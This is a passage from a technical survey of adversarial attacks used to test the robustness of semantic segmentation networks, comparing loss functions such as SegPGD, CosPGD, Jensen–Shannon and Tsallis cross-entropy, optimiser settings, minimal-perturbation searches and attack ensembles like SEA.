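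They suggested that the radius decides which loss works better. At a large radius, the attack pushes flipped pixels so far past the decision boundary that they rarely flip back, so it can safely ignore them. Most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary when the radius is small, and many flip back if the attack ignores them. The step size may also matter, because smaller steps should flip fewer pixels back. Gu and colleagues used a fixed step of 0.01, almost a third of their radius, while Croce's group used APGD, which shrinks its step when progress stalls.

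Masking causes a problem for APGD, which measures its progress by whether the loss rises. In the four-pixel example, the masked loss is $-\log 0.95 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.56$. If the attack flips the pixel at 0.6, that pixel's term vanishes and the loss drops to 0.05, even though the attack has succeeded on that pixel. Croce and colleagues therefore applied the mask only when computing the gradient.

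### Weights that change smoothly

Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, objected to the hard switch in SegPGD. When $\lambda$ is 0, a pixel with a true-class probability of 0.51 has full weight and one at 0.49 has none, so a tiny change in the prediction can change the direction of the attack. Their attack instead weights each pixel's loss by the cosine of the angle between the vector of predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This cosine is

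$$\frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2},$$

which is close to 1 for a confidently correct pixel and close to 0 for a confidently wrong one. With two classes it is 0.72 at a probability of 0.51 and 0.69 at 0.49. Since the cosine requires no decision about whether an output is correct, the same weighting also applies to optical flow.

If we treat the cosine as a fixed weight, the share of the gradient from the pixel with a true-class probability of 0.01 falls from 44% to about 2%, and the share from the pixel at 0.6 rises to 57%. In the published formula, however, the gradient also passes through the cosine. With two classes, the product of cosine and cross-entropy is largest when the true class has a probability of about 0.41, so an attack that follows the full gradient raises the true-class probability of the pixels at 0.2 and 0.01 towards 0.41. These pixels stay misclassified but move closer to the decision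 boundary.

On PASCAL VOC, Agnihotri and colleagues attacked DeepLabV3, another common segmentation network, with 100 steps at a radius of about 8/255. PGD left an mIoU of 6.8%, SegPGD 2.7% and CosPGD almost 0. CosPGD also changed direction less often from one step to the next. After three steps, SegPGD made PSPNet look more robust than DeepLabV3, but from five steps onwards it ranked them the other way round. CosPGD ranked DeepLabV3 as more robust from the start. These networks had no defence, and all three attacks broke them almost completely at this radius, so the comparison shows mainly that CosPGD is faster.

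A different loss can reduce the weight of wrong pixels without any added factor. Croce and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are the prediction $p$ and the correct label $e_y$. With $m$ as their average and KL as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a related but asymmetric measure,

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(e_y \,\|\, m).$$

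This loss can't exceed $\log 2$, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient with respect to the scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, p_y \log\frac{1+p_y}{p_y},$$

which goes to 0 as $p_y$ does. In the example, the share of the pixel at 0.01 drops to 8%. The largest share, 48%, now belongs to the pixel at 0.2, which is wrong but could still flip back. This loss therefore protects earlier successes much better than the masked loss does.

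Croce and colleagues also tried their new losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this, because training must correct confidently wrong predictions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives these almost no gradient.

### Tsallis cross-entropy

Each of these losses fixes in advance how much attention a pixel gets at a given confidence. Matyasko and colleagues introduced a loss with an adjustable parameter $q$, called the Tsallis cross-entropy:

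$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y} = -p_y^{-q} = p_y^{\,1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{p_y}\Big).$$

Since $-1/p_y$ is the derivative of ordinary cross-entropy, the new loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient at each pixel by $p_y^{\,1-q}$. As $q$ approaches 1, this weight approaches 1 everywhere and the loss becomes cross-entropy. At $q = 0$ the loss is $1-p_y$, the probability the model gives to wrong classes. Lower values of $q$ reduce the weight of wrong pixels further.

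To find which pixels get the most attention, Matyasko and colleagues multiplied the lower bound on the squared cross-entropy gradient by the square of this weight. Apart from a constant, the result is $p_y^{\,2(1-q)}(1-p_y)^2$. The derivative of its logarithm is zero where

$$\frac{2(1-q)}{p_y} = \frac{2}{1-p_y}, \qquad \text{that is, where}\quad p_y = \frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

The peak is at 0.75 for $q=-2$, at 0.67 for $q=-1$, at 0.5 for $q=0$ and at 0 for $q=1$. These are the true peaks of the gradient when there are two classes, but only the peaks of the lower bound when there are more.

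The table shows the four pixels' shares of the total gradient length under each loss, in rounded percentages. The CosPGD row again treats the cosine as a fixed weight.

| Loss | Pixel at 0.95 | Pixel at 0.6 | Pixel at 0.2 | Pixel at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Tsallis, q = 1) | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |
| Masked, or SegPGD at its first step | 11 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD halfway through | 5 | 38 | 25 | 32 |
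| CosPGD | 9 | 57 | 33 | 2 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 6 | 39 | 48 | 8 |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 6 | 38 | 44 | 12 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 10 | 52 | 35 | 2 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 20 | 65 | 14 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 32 | 64 | 5 | 0 |

On these pixels, CosPGD behaves much like Tsallis cross-entropy with $q=0$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves much like it with $q=0.5$. The lower values of $q$ give the confident pixel at 0.95 a larger share of the total gradient than either, and that share is substantial. They do so only by shrinking the other gradients, because the weight $p_y^{\,1-q}$ never exceeds 1 when $q$ is below 1. If the model is so confident that a pixel's gradient is practically zero, none of these losses can restore it.

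Matyasko and colleagues first tested fixed values of $q$ on one adversarially trained model for each of three datasets. On PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, the value that lowered accuracy most was 0.5 at a radius of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. This fits Croce and colleagues' suggestion that an attack can safely neglect wrong pixels only at large radii. Cityscapes did not show the same pattern, as the best value was −2 at 0.25/255 and −1 at both 0.5/255 and 1/255.

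Since no single value of $q$ was best everywhere, the attack, called TsallisPGD, raises $q$ steadily as it runs. The sweep from −2 to 1 was chosen from six pairs of start and end values tried on held-out validation images. With this sweep, the attack first targets pixels that the model classifies correctly with fair confidence, and it ends with ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD's loss is also nearly cross-entropy by its last step.

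### The losses compared with the same optimiser

An attack combines a loss with a method for choosing steps, and many published comparisons changed both at once. Croce and colleagues gave every attack 300 steps, but they ran their own losses with APGD and a radius that shrinks during the attack. They ran the older SegPGD and CosPGD losses with plain PGD, which is a weaker optimiser.

In May 2026 Matyasko and colleagues tested every loss with APGD, the shrinking radius, 300 steps and one random start. They attacked seven models at three radii each, making 21 settings. Four were PSPNets, two undefended and two with an earlier form of adversarial training, attacked at radii from 0.25/255 to 1/255. The other three were stronger models that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially, two UPerNets and one Segmenter, attacked at radii from 4/255 to 12/255. The table gives each loss's average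 rank, where 1 is the most damaging, and the last column gives the pixel accuracy that remained on the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255.

| Loss | Average rank, accuracy | Average rank, mIoU | Accuracy left in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.95 | 5.86 | 53.1% |
| SegPGD | 4.05 | 3.52 | 35.9% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 3.71 | 3.86 | 38.4% |
| CosPGD | 2.81 | 2.57 | 34.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 2.43 | 2.76 | 31.5% |
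| Tsallis, q from −2 to 1 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 30.7% |

A tester who used only cross-entropy would have overestimated this UPerNet's accuracy under attack by 22 points. Any of the other losses would have removed most of that error. Averaged over the 21 settings, accuracy under attack with the Tsallis loss was 10.3 points lower than with cross-entropy but only 0.3 points lower than with the masked loss. Replacing plain cross-entropy therefore matters much more than choosing among the better losses.

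The masked loss beat the Tsallis loss on accuracy in five settings, all on PSPNets. The largest difference was on the defended Cityscapes model at 1/255, where the masked loss left 2.7% of pixels correct and the Tsallis loss left 4.1%. CosPGD had the lowest mIoU in four settings, including the same model at 0.25/255, with 32.1% against 32.8%. The masked loss did worst on the stronger models at small radii. On the UPerNet at 4/255, it left 89.2% accuracy, slightly more than plain cross-entropy did. The Tsallis loss doesn't have this weakness, which largely explains its better average rank.

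The group that proposed the winning loss also ran the comparison, and chose the sweep on validation images from the same datasets. The competing losses had no comparable tuning. Small differences are also hard to interpret, because cross-entropy scored 52.4% on this UPerNet at 12/255 in the experiment with fixed values of $q$ and 53.1% in the comparison of losses.

Much of the apparent weakness of the two older losses, CosPGD and SegPGD, probably came from the optimiser. In Croce and colleagues' tests on this UPerNet at 12/255, CosPGD left 56.6% accuracy and SegPGD 45.3%. With the same optimiser as the other losses, these figures fell to 34.6% and 35.9%, and CosPGD became the stronger attack of the two. The masked loss, which had the stronger optimiser in both studies, left 31.5% both times. The two groups may also have implemented CosPGD differently, since Croce's group had no published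 code to work from and computed the cosine from sigmoid outputs instead of softmax probabilities.

Testing with a single loss can still overestimate robustness. When Matyasko and colleagues attacked this UPerNet with several fixed values of $q$ and kept the most damaging result for each image, accuracy at 12/255 fell to 27.2%, although no single value had brought it below 31.5%. Different losses are evidently more effective on different images, which is why attacks such as SEA use an ensemble of them.

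### An attack that starts with the least confident pixels

TsallisPGD starts with fairly confident pixels and moves towards less confident ones. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, proposed the reverse order in January 2026. They found that an attack restricted to correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had very little effect. Their attack, EroSeg, therefore begins with correct pixels whose confidence is below a threshold and raises the threshold at each step:

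$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\quad \beta = 0.8.$$

They describe this as a perturbation that spreads from vulnerable pixels to their stable neighbours. However, the formula depends only on confidence, not position, so any spatial spread must come from overlapping receptive fields and from the tendency of uncertain pixels to lie near object boundaries. The threshold rises quickly. It is 0.91 at the first step, which excludes the pixel at 0.95 in the four-pixel example, then 0.96 at the second and above 0.99 by the fourth. From then on, EroSeg is almost the same as masked cross-entropy, except that it weights object pixels by 0.7 and background pixels by 0.3.

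On PASCAL VOC, EroSeg brought the mIoU of DeepLabV3 and PSPNet below 3% in ten steps and did better than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and an attack called RP-PGD at every length up to 50 steps. Song and colleagues did not test it against the masked, Jensen–Shannon or Tsallis losses, so we don't know how it compares with them. Comparing it with masked cross-entropy would be especially useful, because it would show whether the first few steps make any difference.

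### A loss for mIoU

None of the six losses in the 2026 comparison takes a pixel's class into account. This is appropriate for pixel accuracy, which counts every pixel equally, but not for mIoU, which counts every class equally and so gives more weight to a pixel from a rare class.

An attack can't easily maximise the damage to mIoU directly, even apart from its lack of a usable gradient. Since testers pool the counts over the whole test set, the effect of changing one image depends on the results for all the others. Croce and colleagues avoided this problem by deriving an upper limit on mIoU that splits into separate terms for each image. The denominator of a class's IoU is the number of pixels of that class in the test set, $N_s$ for class $s$, plus the false positives. Leaving out the false positives can only make the denominator smaller, so

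$$\mathrm{IoU}_s \;\le\; \frac{TP_s}{N_s}.$$

This fraction is the accuracy on class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and writing $TP_{si}$ for the true positives of class $s$ in image $i$, gives

$$\mathrm{mIoU} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \sum_s \frac{TP_{si}}{N_s}.$$

The right side is the class-balanced accuracy, in which each correct pixel of class $s$ contributes $1/(K N_s)$ regardless of the predictions in other images. In the earlier ten-pixel image, which has eight road pixels and two pedestrian pixels, flipping one pedestrian pixel lowers this average by 25 percentage points and flipping one road pixel lowers it by 6.25.

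The resulting loss divides the masked cross-entropy by the number of pixels in the true class. Croce and colleagues counted these pixels in the training set so that the attack used no information from the test set. In the four-pixel example, suppose that the pixel at 0.95 is a pedestrian, the pixel at 0.6 is road, and the training set has 50 times as many road pixels as pedestrian pixels. Balancing the masked loss in this way raises the pedestrian pixel's share of the gradient from 11% to 86% and lowers the road pixel's share from 89% to 14%.

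The limit is not tight. In the ten-pixel image, it is 10 points above the mIoU when the pedestrian vanishes and 25 points above it for the false alarm. Attacking class-balanced accuracy does not directly favour false positives in the classes where they would reduce the IoU most. Even so, in 15 of 18 cases the balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks that Croce and colleagues compared. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet at 12/255, it left an mIoU of 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the plain masked loss. But it also left more pixels correct, 36.9% compared with 31.5%.

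Matyasko and colleagues left the balanced loss out of their comparison. Both groups tested the two UPerNets and the Segmenter at the same three radii, and their figures for the plain masked loss agree to within a point, so the results should be roughly comparable. In seven of these nine settings, the balanced loss left a lower mIoU than the Tsallis loss. At 12/255 on the PASCAL VOC model, for instance, mIoU was 6.7% with the balanced loss and 9.7% with the Tsallis loss. The Tsallis loss therefore has the best average rank for mIoU only among losses that were not designed for mIoU. Multiplying its weight by the class weight might lower mIoU further. Until someone tests that, a tester who reports mIoU should run the balanced loss as well.

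## Setting the steps, the radius and the search for the smallest perturbation

After choosing the loss, the tester has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the starting point. These settings can change the measured accuracy by several points, even with the same model and loss. The tester also has to decide whether to maximise the damage within a fixed radius or search for the smallest radius that causes a given amount of damage.

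### Step size

Plain PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps cross the allowed range quickly but cannot reach a precise value, and small steps are slow. When Croce and colleagues tested the older losses at a radius of 12/255, they used a step of 0.006, or about 1.5/255. Sixteen steps of that size cross the full range from −12/255 to +12/255. If the best change for some colour value lies between two reachable values, a 300-step attack jumps back and forth across it for the remaining steps.

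APGD, which Croce and Hein published for classifiers in 2020, adjusts the step size based on the loss. It starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss has kept rising. If it hasn't, APGD halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. After five halvings, the step is 1/32 of its original size, so one run combines a coarse search with a fine one.

Projected Adam is an alternative that adapts the step for each colour value separately. It applies Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, to the image and then returns the perturbation to within the radius. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one colour value at step $t$, the update is essentially

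$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = P_\varepsilon\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}\Big).$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ a running average of its square. If the gradient stays at 0.3, the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ approaches 1 and the value moves by the full step $\alpha$. If the gradient alternates between 0.3 and −0.3, the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel in $m_t$, and with the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the value moves by only about a twentieth of $\alpha$. This could help a joint attack, because the pixels' gradients may conflict at some colour values and agree at others.

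The measured benefit of projected Adam over PGD is small. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked six PSPNets on Cityscapes at a radius of 0.03, about 8/255, with 120 steps of each method. Projected Adam left a lower mIoU than PGD on five of the six, by at most 1.4 points. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, later used 200 steps of 2/255 with AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that replaces $v_t$ with its largest value so far. Neither study compared projected Adam with APGD on the same loss, so they don't show which is better.

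### The number of steps

The number of steps matters much more. Halmosi and Jelasity also ran PGD with 6 steps and with 120 on the same six networks. On the five adversarially trained ones, the longer attack removed 40% to 63% of the mIoU that remained after the shorter one. In one case the score halved, from 28.7% to 14.3%.

Croce et al. (2024) report a longer study in the supplement to *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation*. They ran an ensemble of three losses on their adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC, with 50, 100, 200, 300 and 500 steps per loss. Accuracy and mIoU dropped substantially between 50 and 300 steps, but another 200 steps lowered them by only about 0.1 points, so Croce et al. chose 300.

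The attack reached this plateau without finding the worst case. At 12/255 the ensemble left 28.1% of pixels correct, while the combination of Tsallis losses, also with 300 steps each, left 27.2%. More steps strengthen an attack only up to a limit that depends on the losses it uses.

Single-label attacks often need far fewer steps, with a median of three for the undefended ResNet-50. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a defence raises the number of steps for classifiers too. Six steps of PGD were enough to cut the undefended PSPNet's mIoU to 2.1%, and 120 steps cut it to 0.6%. The evidence for using many steps therefore comes mainly from defended segmentation models, and nobody seems to have compared a classifier and a segmentation model with the same backbone and defence.

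### Restarts and the shrinking radius

A tester could also split 300 steps into three runs of 100 from different random starting points and keep the best result for each image. This is common with classifiers, where one lucky start is enough to flip the label. A joint attack is less likely to depend on one lucky start, because its score averages over many pixels. When Croce et al. repeated their evaluation with three random seeds, the standard deviation of each score was at most 0.4 points. Each score is an average over 1,449 images, however, so restarts might still help on individual images.

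Croce and colleagues found a better use for the steps. They noticed in early experiments that attacks sometimes got stuck whichever loss they used. A larger radius eventually brought the accuracy down to zero, so the gradients did contain useful information and gradient masking was not the cause. They therefore let the attack begin outside the permitted radius and then narrowed it:

1. Run APGD for 90 steps at a radius of $2\varepsilon$.
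2. Project the result to $1.5\varepsilon$ and run another 90 steps from there.
3. Project the result to $\varepsilon$ and run the last 120 steps.

For a target radius of 8/255, the three radii are 16/255, 12/255 and 8/255. A colour value that the first stage has raised by 14/255 starts the second stage at +12/255. If it stays there, it starts the third at +8/255. A value raised by 3/255 passes through both projections unchanged. The final stage therefore starts from a pattern of changes that worked at a larger radius, which is probably better than starting from random noise. Only images from the last stage count, since the earlier ones exceed the target radius.

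The group compared the shrinking radius with 300 steps at a constant radius and with three restarts of 100 steps. They used the UPerNet for PASCAL VOC, several losses, and radii of 8/255 and 12/255. The shrinking radius gave the lowest accuracy in almost every case and the lowest mIoU in all of them. At 12/255, it often reduced accuracy much further than the alternatives did. It also lowered the worst-case result over all the losses. The experiment covers one model at two fairly large radii, so the benefit at small radii is less certain.

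### Why two studies disagree about CosPGD

At 12/255 on this UPerNet, CosPGD did far more damage with the optimiser of Matyasko and colleagues than with the fixed-step PGD of Croce and colleagues. Both groups used 300 steps and evaluated central crops. Croce's group had tuned the step size only at 4/255 and 8/255, so its step size at 12/255 was an extrapolation.

SegPGD had the same change of optimiser, so it is a useful control. The table shows the percentage of pixels still classified correctly at 12/255 on the three models that both groups attacked.

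| Model | Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD with shrinking radius | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | CosPGD | 56.6 | 34.6 | 22.0 |
| UPerNet, PASCAL VOC | SegPGD | 45.3 | 35.9 | 9.4 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | CosPGD | 19.5 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
| UPerNet, ADE20K | SegPGD | 5.5 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | CosPGD | 25.6 | 9.6 | 16.0 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | SegPGD | 17.4 | 10.4 | 7.0 |

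Both groups ran the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses with APGD and the shrinking radius, and their results for each loss agree to within a point on all three models. A difference in the models or the images is therefore an unlikely explanation. The better optimiser improved SegPGD by up to 9.4 points, but CosPGD improved by 9 to 15 points more than SegPGD on each model, so something besides the optimiser probably contributed.

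The most likely candidate is Croce and colleagues' use of sigmoid outputs in the cosine weight. A sigmoid converts each class score separately to a number between 0 and 1. Matyasko and colleagues plot the weight against the predicted probability of the true class, which suggests that they used softmax. Suppose a model with two classes gives a pixel's true class a score of 2 and the wrong class 6, so the pixel is misclassified. With softmax its weight is 0.02, and the attack almost ignores it. With sigmoid outputs its weight is 0.66. If the scores are swapped, so that the pixel is classified correctly, the sigmoid weight is 0.75. The sigmoid version hardly distinguishes correct pixels from wrong ones here, so the attack is close to plain cross-entropy.

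The scores fit this explanation. On the PASCAL VOC UPerNet, CosPGD in the earlier study left 89.0% accuracy at 4/255 and 77.8% at 8/255, while plain cross-entropy in the later study left 89.0% and 77.2%. If CosPGD would gain about as much from APGD as SegPGD did, the optimiser accounts for less than half of the 22-point gap at 12/255. This is only an estimate, since one loss may gain more from APGD than another. Running both versions of CosPGD with APGD would settle the question.

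### Searching for the smallest perturbation

All of these attacks hold the radius fixed. The alternative is to fix the damage and minimise the perturbation. Halmosi and Jelasity write this problem as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{PE}\big(f(X+\delta),\, y\big) \ge \mu,$$

where PE is the pixel error, the share of pixels that the model gets wrong, and $\mu$ is the required share, usually 99%. The result for each image is a distance instead of an accuracy.

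Dense Adversary Generation (Xie et al., 2017) is an early attack that testers have used for this purpose. At each step it moves the image along the summed gradients of the target pixels that the model still classifies correctly, and it stops when none are left or when it reaches the maximum number of steps. The attack neither limits nor minimizes the size of the perturbation, so the tester records the size at the end.

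The step size therefore limits how precisely this attack can be used to measure the smallest perturbation. Halmosi and Jelasity ran it for up to 200 steps with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.003. If each step moves the most affected colour value by the full step size, 200 steps of 0.001 can add up to 51/255. A single step of 0.003 is about 0.8/255, which can be more than is needed to fool an undefended network. The attack also does badly against some defended models, although it succeeds on a few where stronger methods fail.

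ALMA prox, which Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed published in 2023, minimises the perturbation explicitly. This is difficult because the number of wrong pixels changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the size of the perturbation depends only on the largest change to any colour value.

The method deals with the first by turning the constraint into penalties. Let $d_a$ be the score of the correct class at pixel $a$ minus the highest score of any other class, so that the pixel is wrong when $d_a$ is negative. In its simplest form, a penalised version of the problem is

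$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty + \sum_a \lambda_a \max\big(0,\, d_a(\delta)\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda_a$ sets the weight of the penalty for leaving pixel $a$ correct. A typical method raises the multiplier while the pixel stays correct and lowers it once the pixel is wrong. Multipliers thus act much like the pixel weights in SegPGD or CosPGD, except that each one depends on its pixel's history during the attack. If the target is to make 99% of pixels wrong, the attack can also ignore the 1% that are hardest to change.

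A proximal step deals with the second difficulty. After a gradient step on the penalties has produced a perturbation $v$, the method replaces it with

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta - v\|_2^2 + s\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

where $s$ sets how strongly to shrink. The solution trims the largest changes to a common level and leaves the rest alone, and the total amount trimmed equals $s$. If three colour values have changed by 5, 3 and 1 units and $s$ is 3, the new changes are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. The attack alternates between the two, so the penalties push pixels over the decision boundary while the proximal step removes any excess.

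Very small perturbations are enough to fool undefended networks. On a randomly selected Cityscapes image, Halmosi and Jelasity used ALMA prox to make an ordinary PSPNet mislabel 99.18% of the pixels with a perturbation of 0.0011, or about 0.28/255. If the original colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, rounding the attacked image's values to whole numbers would remove the perturbation. Halmosi and Jelasity consider perturbations visible from about 0.015, or 3.8/255.

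### Comparing the two kinds of attack

A fixed radius suits a tester who knows which changes an attacker could make, or who wants to compare a model with published scores. It measures partial damage, but it can't distinguish between models whose accuracy is zero. For example, two undefended models may both score 0% at 8/255 even though one fails at 0.2/255 and the other at 2/255. A search for the smallest perturbation can reveal this difference.

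The result of that search depends heavily on the required share of wrong pixels. A model might get 95% of pixels wrong at a perturbation of 1/255 but the last few only at 20/255, so it would look very robust with a target of 99%. Halmosi and Jelasity reduced this problem by recording the pixel error that each attack reached. They could then also plot the distribution of perturbation sizes for lower targets, counting the size as infinite wherever an attack missed the target.

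To compare the two kinds of attack, a tester has to convert the results of one into the form of the other, and a careless conversion favours one of them. Halmosi and colleagues shrank any ALMA prox perturbation larger than 8/255 to fit within that limit. They then measured the mIoU of DeepLabV3 networks on Cityscapes, computing it for each image and averaging over images. On an undefended network, ALMA prox reduced the score to 1.9%, while taking the most damaging of ten attacks on each image reduced it to 0. On one of the adversarially trained networks, ALMA prox lowered the score only from 33.4% to 30.9%, while the most damaging of the ten lowered it to 15.9%.

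ALMA prox is at a disadvantage in both cases. On an easy image, it stops at 99% and leaves most of the radius unused. On a hard image, it may find a perturbation of 20/255 that no longer works after shrinking. The group also excluded background pixels from the smallest-perturbation attacks on PASCAL VOC but not from the fixed-radius attacks. A fair comparison would include the same pixels in both.

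To compare fixed-radius attacks with ALMA prox, which searches for the smallest perturbation, Croce et al. used ALMA prox's success criterion. They counted how often each attack failed to make 99% of pixels wrong within a given radius on 160 PASCAL VOC images. The attacks performed similarly on an undefended UPerNet. On an adversarially trained UPerNet at a radius of 32/255, APGD with the masked loss succeeded on every image, while ALMA prox failed on 77%. APGD used 300 steps and ALMA prox used 500.

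This is strong evidence that ALMA prox, at least with its default settings, greatly overestimates the perturbation needed to break a defended model. The step counts favour APGD somewhat, because a fixed-radius attack tests only one radius per run. APGD needs 3,000 steps to cover the ten radii that the supplement plots for this model, while a single run of ALMA prox covers them all. A tester can also use APGD to find the smallest radius for each image by repeatedly halving the search range. Narrowing a range of 16/255 to 0.25/255 takes six runs, or 1,800 steps.

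### Lessons from tests of classifier attacks

Research on how to judge attacks still deals mostly with classifiers. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises AttackBench, which ran 102 attacks on nine networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. AttackBench limited every attack to the same total number of forward passes (which compute the prediction) and backward passes (which compute the gradient). It kept the best perturbation each attack found within this limit, whereas many attack libraries return the one from the last step.

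AttackBench compares attacks by their curves of accuracy against radius. For each network, it builds a lower envelope from the lowest accuracy that any attack reached at each radius. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its curve and this envelope, and is 100% when the two coincide. The method treats both kinds of attack alike and does not require each image to have only one label. But a perfect score only means that no other tested attack did better, and all of them may have missed the worst case.

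The most useful finding for segmentation is that an attack's score can depend heavily on the library that implements it. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Similar details may well explain the disagreement over CosPGD. The 2026 comparison of segmentation losses by Matyasko and colleagues also used equal budgets, but it did not compare optimisers or include any smallest-perturbation attacks.

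### A default set-up and its cost

These results support the following settings for a test of a whole scene:

| Choice | Default |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | APGD |
| Steps | 300 per loss and radius: 90 at 2ε, 90 at 1.5ε and 120 at ε |
| Starting point | One random start |
| Radii | At least three, including one large enough to bring accuracy close to zero |
| Losses | Tsallis for pixel accuracy, balanced masked cross-entropy for mIoU |
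| Result to keep | The most damaging image from the last 120 steps, judged by the reported score |

The large radius is a check, since a model that stays accurate there may be masking its gradients. The last row matters because the image with the highest loss does not always have the most wrong pixels. mIoU depends on the whole test set, so the tester can select images by class-balanced accuracy instead.

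Two further checks are quick to run. The first is to run the masked loss on the public PASCAL VOC UPerNet at a radius of 12/255, where two groups independently measured 31.5% accuracy. A much higher figure suggests a fault in the code. The second is to repeat the attack with 500 steps on a small sample of images. If accuracy drops by more than a few tenths of a point, 300 steps are too few for that model. An undefended model may score zero at every radius, so the tester should add a smallest-perturbation search for it.

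Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass. Running 300 steps on each of the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC therefore takes 434,700 pairs of passes for one loss at one radius, and testing two losses at three radii takes about 2.6 million. A graphics processor that handled ten pairs per second would need about three days. Scoring the same images without an attack takes 1,449 forward passes, or a few minutes at most.

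## Combining attacks, scoring the damage and re-testing published models

Attacking each image with several losses produces several attacked versions, and no single loss always produces the most damaging one. An attack ensemble keeps the most damaging version of each image. Croce and colleagues built the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) and re-tested published models with it. Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks on a larger set of models. On the models both groups tested, they found nearly the same share of correct pixels. They still disagree about whether the best of these models are robust, mainly because they score the damage differently.

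### Keeping the worst result for each image

SEA runs three losses: the masked cross-entropy, its class-balanced version and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each gets 300 steps of APGD with the shrinking radius. For pixel accuracy, combining the results is simple. If attack $j$ finds the perturbation $\delta_{ij}$ for image $i$, and $\mathrm{acc}_i(\delta_{ij})$ is the share of that image's pixels that stay correct, the ensemble's score over $I$ images is

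$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\ \min_j\ \mathrm{acc}_i(\delta_{ij}).$$

Suppose attack A leaves 60% of the pixels correct in one image and 20% in another, while attack B leaves 30% and 50%. Each attack averages 40%, but the ensemble averages 25% because it keeps the lower result for each image.

The tester has to take the minimum over whole images, not over single pixels, because a real attacker can submit only one version of each image.

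The table shows what each loss contributes on the adversarially trained UPerNet for PASCAL VOC. Each cell gives pixel accuracy and then pooled mIoU, in percent. The figures for the pair come from the supplement by Croce et al.

| Losses | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
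| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| Masked and Jensen–Shannon | 88.6 / 64.9 | 72.2 / 35.2 | 29.4 / 6.0 |
| All three (SEA) | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 8/255, the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses leave almost the same accuracy when used separately, but combining them lowers accuracy by nearly two more points, so they must be most damaging on different images. SEA uses three times as many steps as a single loss, but the extra steps don't explain the gain, since running each loss for more than 300 steps barely helps. At 4/255, the ensemble adds almost nothing.

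The effect on mIoU is larger. At 8/255, the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses each leave mIoU above 40%, but combining them lowers it to 35.2%. The balanced loss, the only one of the three designed for mIoU, leaves 38.4%. Choosing well between the results of two attacks can therefore lower mIoU more than using a loss designed for it.

### Choosing attacks for pooled mIoU

Pooled mIoU makes it difficult to choose the best attack for each image, because that choice can depend on which attacks the tester picks for the other images. For example, a test set might contain two images, one with 90 road pixels and 10 pedestrian pixels, and the other with 900 road pixels. In the first image, attack A makes the model label all the pedestrian pixels as road, and attack B makes it label 40 road pixels as pedestrian. In the second, attack A changes nothing, and attack B makes the model label 400 road pixels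 as pedestrian.

| Attack on image 1 | Attack on image 2 | Road IoU | Pedestrian IoU | Pooled mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 99.0% | 0% | 49.5% |
| B | A | 96.0% | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| A | B | 59.0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| B | B | 55.6% | 2.2% | 28.9% |

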